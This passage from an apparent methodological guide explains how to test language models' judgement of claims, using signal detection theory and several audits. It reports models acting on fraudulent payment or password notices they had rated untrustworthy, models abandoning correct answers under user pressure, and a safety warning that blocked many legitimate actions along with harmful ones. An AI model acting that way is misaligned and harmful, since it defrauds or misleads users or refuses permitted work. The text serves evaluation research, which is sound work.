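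In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that models often act on notices they judge untrustworthy. They wrote 196 false notices, such as requests for a payment or a password, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same invented organisation. Five models rated each notice's credibility, and then a user asked them to act on it with simulated tools. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the false notices they had just rated untrustworthy.

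Asking for the rating also changed what the models did. When Kanaan and colleagues left it out, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points. A test that asks for a label on every claim may therefore make a model look more careful than it is in ordinary use. The tester should ask for the labels in one conversation and ask the board's question, "Should we buy these?", in another.

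### Why catching bad claims is not enough

If a test contains only unsupported claims, as Wan and colleagues' experiment on fabricated evidence did, a model that rejects everything scores 100%.

Including good claims helps only if the score gives them enough weight. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes that differed by one sentence, which contained an error in one note and was correct in the other. The models saw each note separately and said whether it contained an error. A common score for such tasks is F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were right. If half the notes contain errors, a model that always answers "error" catches all of them and is right in half of its alarms:

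F1 = 2 × (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

That looks respectable for a model that can't tell the notes apart, so Zhang and Beheshti also counted how often a model judged both notes in a pair correctly. The model that always answers "error" gets 0% on this measure, and tossing a coin for each note gets 25%. Thirteen of the 15 models scored below chance, although their F1 scores looked moderate. When a model flagged both notes, it had usually cited the faulty sentence in the note that contained the error, which suggests it could find the right place but couldn't tell whether the sentence there was wrong.

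### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. When applied to documents, the theory assumes that each claim seems more or less believable to the model, and that the model accepts a claim if its believability passes a threshold. Supported claims seem more believable on average than unsupported ones, but the two groups overlap. The theory usually assumes that believability follows a bell curve of the same width in each group.

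The calculation needs two rates. H is the share of supported claims that the model accepts, and F is the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. (This F has nothing to do with the claim about the 31% fall.)

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two groups. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between those centres. A negative c means that the model tends to accept claims, and a positive c means that it tends to reject them.

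Here are two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted (H) | 90% | 55% |
| Unsupported claims accepted (F) | 60% | 20% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| z(F) | 0.25 | −0.84 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.77 | 0.36 |

Models A and B are almost equally able to tell good claims from bad, but a test using only unsupported claims would make B look twice as good, because it rejects 80% of them and A rejects 40%. If B lowered its threshold for accepting claims to match A's, it would accept about 89% of supported claims and 61% of unsupported ones, nearly the same as A.

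Plain accuracy doesn't settle whether A or B is better, because it depends on the share of claims that are supported. If 80% of a document's claims are supported, A judges 80% of all the claims correctly and B 60%. If only 20% are supported, A gets 50% right and B 75%. Counting the pairs a model gets right has a similar weakness. A model with a d′ of 1 that flagged 99% of faulty notes would also flag about 91% of correct ones. If its two judgements in each pair were independent, it would get only 9% of pairs right, so a score below 25% doesn't prove that a model can't tell faulty notes from correct ones.

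The distinction matters when someone tries to improve a model, because a prompt that makes the model more cautious can change c without changing d′. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports this pattern for models deciding whether to refuse unsafe requests. Gemini 3.6 Flash's response to one of the warnings that Kanaan and colleagues tried also fits the pattern. The warning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. If an action counts as acceptance, c rises from −0.34 to 0.76 and d′ falls from 1.78 to 1.43. The fall in d′ could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the warning made Gemini's actions more discriminating. The warning did improve discrimination in the models' credibility ratings, which is another reason to score both actions and ratings.

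With 100 claims of each kind, the 95% margin of error on d′ for model A or B is about 0.4, far more than the gap of 0.06 between them. The real margin would be wider because claims from the same letter aren't independent. When a rate is 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to the count and one case to the total before calculating the rate.

The theory might also describe a particular model badly. *Represented but misread* (2026) shows a way to check this with models that judged whether an AI or a person wrote each text. The experimenters swapped the order of the two answers and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Both changes could shift the criterion but should not change d′. A tester could do the same by telling a model what share of a letter's claims is unsupported. Some settings, however, change both measures. In *LLMs as Signal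 Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that raising temperature, which makes a model's output more random, increased discrimination and moved the criterion in 168,000 trials with three models.

### Users who push for right and wrong answers

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection to the related question of whether models give in to users for good reasons. It draws on Sperber and colleagues' theory of epistemic vigilance.

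Researchers asked seven models up to 1,860 exam questions each, repeating each question several times, and kept the questions on which a model's answer stayed the same. A simulated user then asked the model to change its answer, pushing a wrong answer if the model had been right and the right answer if it had been wrong. The user might disagree without giving a reason, claim expertise, repeat the demand, or name a textbook without saying what was in it. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

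This table shows how often each model gave in:

| Model | Plain disagreement: user wrong / user right | d′ | Textbook named: user wrong / user right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.63 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.64 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.89 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.85 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 |
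| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.62 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.68 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | – | 96% / 98% | – |

(The plain disagreement figures include some conversations in which the user also stated an identity, such as "manager". Llama gave in too often for d′ to mean anything.)

The two GPT-6 models were best at telling right users from wrong ones, but counting only successful corrections would rank them last and Llama first. When users named a textbook, five of the seven models became more likely to give in, and four became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. This happened even though only the right users named real books, which gave an extra clue to any model that recognised the titles. Stronger wording added little, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in.

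Basta and colleagues also tried instructing models to re-check an answer when a user insisted or claimed expertise, and to change it only if the re-check or a specific argument supported the change. When users claimed expertise, the instruction reduced how often GPT-6 Luna gave in from 7% to 1% if the user was wrong, and from 61% to 32% if the user was right. Its discrimination (d′) hardly changed, from 1.75 to 1.86, while its reluctance to give in (c) rose from 0.60 to 1.40. Discrimination improved only in Llama, partly because Llama stopped agreeing with almost everyone.

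The method applies directly to documents, with the tester measuring whether the model accepts a claim instead of whether it gives in to a user. Based on the textbook result, a tester could, for example, add "a university review confirms this" to the purifier brief without saying where to find the review. The result for instructions is less certain to apply to documents, though Pradhan and Goley's checklist of statistical flaws improved discernment in all six models they tested, perhaps because it listed what to look for.

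Other parts fit documents poorly. These users gave no reasons, while a sales letter is full of them. A model may also give in to a user out of deference, which a pasted letter is less likely to prompt. And the model could try to work out the right answer to each exam question, but it can't work out by reasoning alone how many pupils were absent from 40 classrooms.

The experiment also compared different questions, because a model can't be both right and wrong about the same one. Models may have given in more to users who were right partly because the models were less sure of their original answers to those questions. Matched documents avoid this problem because both versions make the same claim with different evidence.

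Models' behaviour in conversation predicted their actions poorly as well. In a second experiment, models worked as support agents who were allowed to change a customer's email address only after the system had verified the customer. Five of the seven never made the change without verification, including DeepSeek and Llama, which had readily abandoned correct answers in conversation. A clear rule and a visible verification result may be easier to follow than one's own judgement, but a letter to a school board usually comes with no such rule or result.

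### Two audits of real products

Audits test the products that people use, with questions about real events. Two appeared in August 2026, one by NPR with NewsGuard and one by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity:

| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies | Claims that Full Fact was about to debunk, many of them about images or videos |
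| Number of questions | 30, two per story | Total not given |
| Wording | One neutral question and one that assumed the story was true | Neutral |
| AI systems | Six chatbots, and the AI summaries of three search engines | Three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok, through developer access |
| Timing | Mid-July 2026 | From February 2026, before and after each fact-check appeared |
| Result | Chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time | 39 major errors in the first five months |

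NPR asked three things about each answer: whether it began with a correct answer or challenged the false premise, whether it analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It counted three yeses as a debunk, three noes as a complete failure and anything else as "muddled". For example, Meta AI said that a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Its caution came in the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped after the first would have missed it.

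AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, though they still debunked most of the stories overall. Google's summaries usually succeeded and Bing's usually failed, but Bing showed one for fewer than half of the questions, so its result depends on a handful of answers. The summaries failed completely more often than ordinary search results did, but the test was easier for a page of results, which failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood.

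All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have passed. The audit shows that chatbots often resist foreign propaganda, but not how often they reject true stories that sound like it. Including 15 true stories about the same countries would have tested for this.

Full Fact didn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors it found. Several entries in its list cover two or more models, so 39 isn't the number of wrong answers either. The list includes a case of too much doubt, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a market fire in 2020 was AI-generated, and repeated this after the fact-check appeared.

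Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's fact-checks were already online, so the retest can't show how the website would have responded on the day a claim began to spread. OpenAI objected that links to social media posts are harder to judge than the images themselves, which is a fair criticism of a test with so many pictures.

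### Why audits and laboratory tests disagree

Chatbots debunked three quarters of the foreign propaganda in NPR's test, yet models in other experiments accepted made-up evidence and rumours as true. Much of the difference probably comes from what the models could look up. NPR's chatbots could search the web, and some of the stories had been circulating for months. When a fact-check exists, a chatbot can find the answer without judging the evidence itself. Full Fact's comparison supports this explanation: Grok and one of the Gemini models corrected several errors by citing Full Fact's articles once they were online. Nobody has published fact-checks of the claims invented for laboratory experiments, or of the purifier brief.

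Scoring rules also affect the results. Lin and Blachez's 2026 audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western chatbots. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which the audit counted as a failure, although a non-answer serves users badly without misleading them.

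A drop in refusals also explains an apparent decline in chatbots' performance between two earlier NewsGuard audits. According to The Decoder, the share of responses that repeated false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. The share that debunked the claim therefore also rose, from 51% to 65%.

Some audits, like NPR's, check only the main facts in an answer, while others look for any mistake. A larger audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, in which 22 broadcasters each asked 30 questions, found that assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time, according to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025). Both results could be true of the same chatbot, because an answer can debunk a false story and still get a date or a source wrong.

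Answers also change from week to week. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating an audit later will probably give different results, because new reporting appears and companies update their systems. This also makes the original audit hard to check, so an auditor should publish every question and answer with its date and the version of the product. Asking repeatedly shows how much the answers vary. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, but some gave outdated figures or applied one UK nation's rules to all four.

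Laboratory tests are better for finding out why a model treated a claim as true, while audits are better for finding out what users see. A tester who wants both could paste matched letters into ordinary consumer products and turn search on in half of the trials.

### Grading the answers

A test with thousands of replies usually needs another model to grade them, and the grader makes mistakes too. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, AI judges reached 86% agreement with a consensus of experts. Suppose a grader misjudges 14% of good answers and 14% of bad ones. If 10% of a model's answers contain errors, the grader will mark about 21% of them as wrong (0.10 × 0.86 + 0.90 × 0.14). People should therefore grade a random sample of the replies without seeing the grader's verdicts.

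Basta and colleagues did this for 100 turns that their judge had decided alone. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement among three people was 0.91 on whether the model had given in, but only 0.47 on how it explained a change of answer. That suggests asking graders narrow questions, such as "Does the reply say who measured the 31%?", rather than whether a reply is fair.

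Graders may also favour their own developer's models. Basta and colleagues used a judge from a model family they weren't testing. *Privacy Washing* (2026) shows why it helps to try a second panel of judges. It used models to look for contradictions in companies' privacy policies, including those of companies that had built the models. When models from uninvolved companies repeated the judging, they confirmed none of the contradictions that the first panel had confirmed in Google's policies. The sample was too small to show favouritism, but those verdicts clearly depended on which models were judging.

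Sometimes the people who set the test disagree about the right answer. When Kanaan and colleagues had two people check a sample of AI-written "misinformation", agreement across four categories was low (kappa 0.15), because the two often disagreed about whether an item was true or unverifiable. They agreed completely on which items were problematic. None of the 150 items checked was demonstrably false, and 114 were true, although models had written them to mislead. A tester can avoid much of this trouble by inventing the documents and also writing the records behind them, such as the district's attendance table. For real documents, several people should label each claim separately, and the tester should report disputed claims apart from the rest.

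The test may also have been in a model's training data. Basta and colleagues repeated 30% of their multiple-choice questions with the options in a new order, and each model's accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points. The models therefore probably hadn't memorised the answer letters, though they could still have memorised the content. Audits lose their value quickly for a similar reason. For example, Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. A tester should keep some of the test letters private and write new ones for each round, with a different product, different figures and sometimes a different correct verdict. Otherwise, a model could learn to mark letters as suspect because they are about air purifiers.

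Graders' politics can affect both the labels and the scores. If everyone who labels the documents supports stricter gun laws, they may call a weak claim from a gun-control group "supported" and a similar one from a gun-rights group "unsupported". A model that shared their views would then score well. One safeguard is to recruit graders from both sides, hide the group's name and publish each side's scores separately. Another is to write mirrored briefs in which the two groups report equally good studies with opposite results. Any consistent difference in the scores must then come from the model or the graders, including their prior beliefs about guns. Having the same graders mark a fixed set of replies with the groups' names swapped would show how much of the difference comes from the graders.
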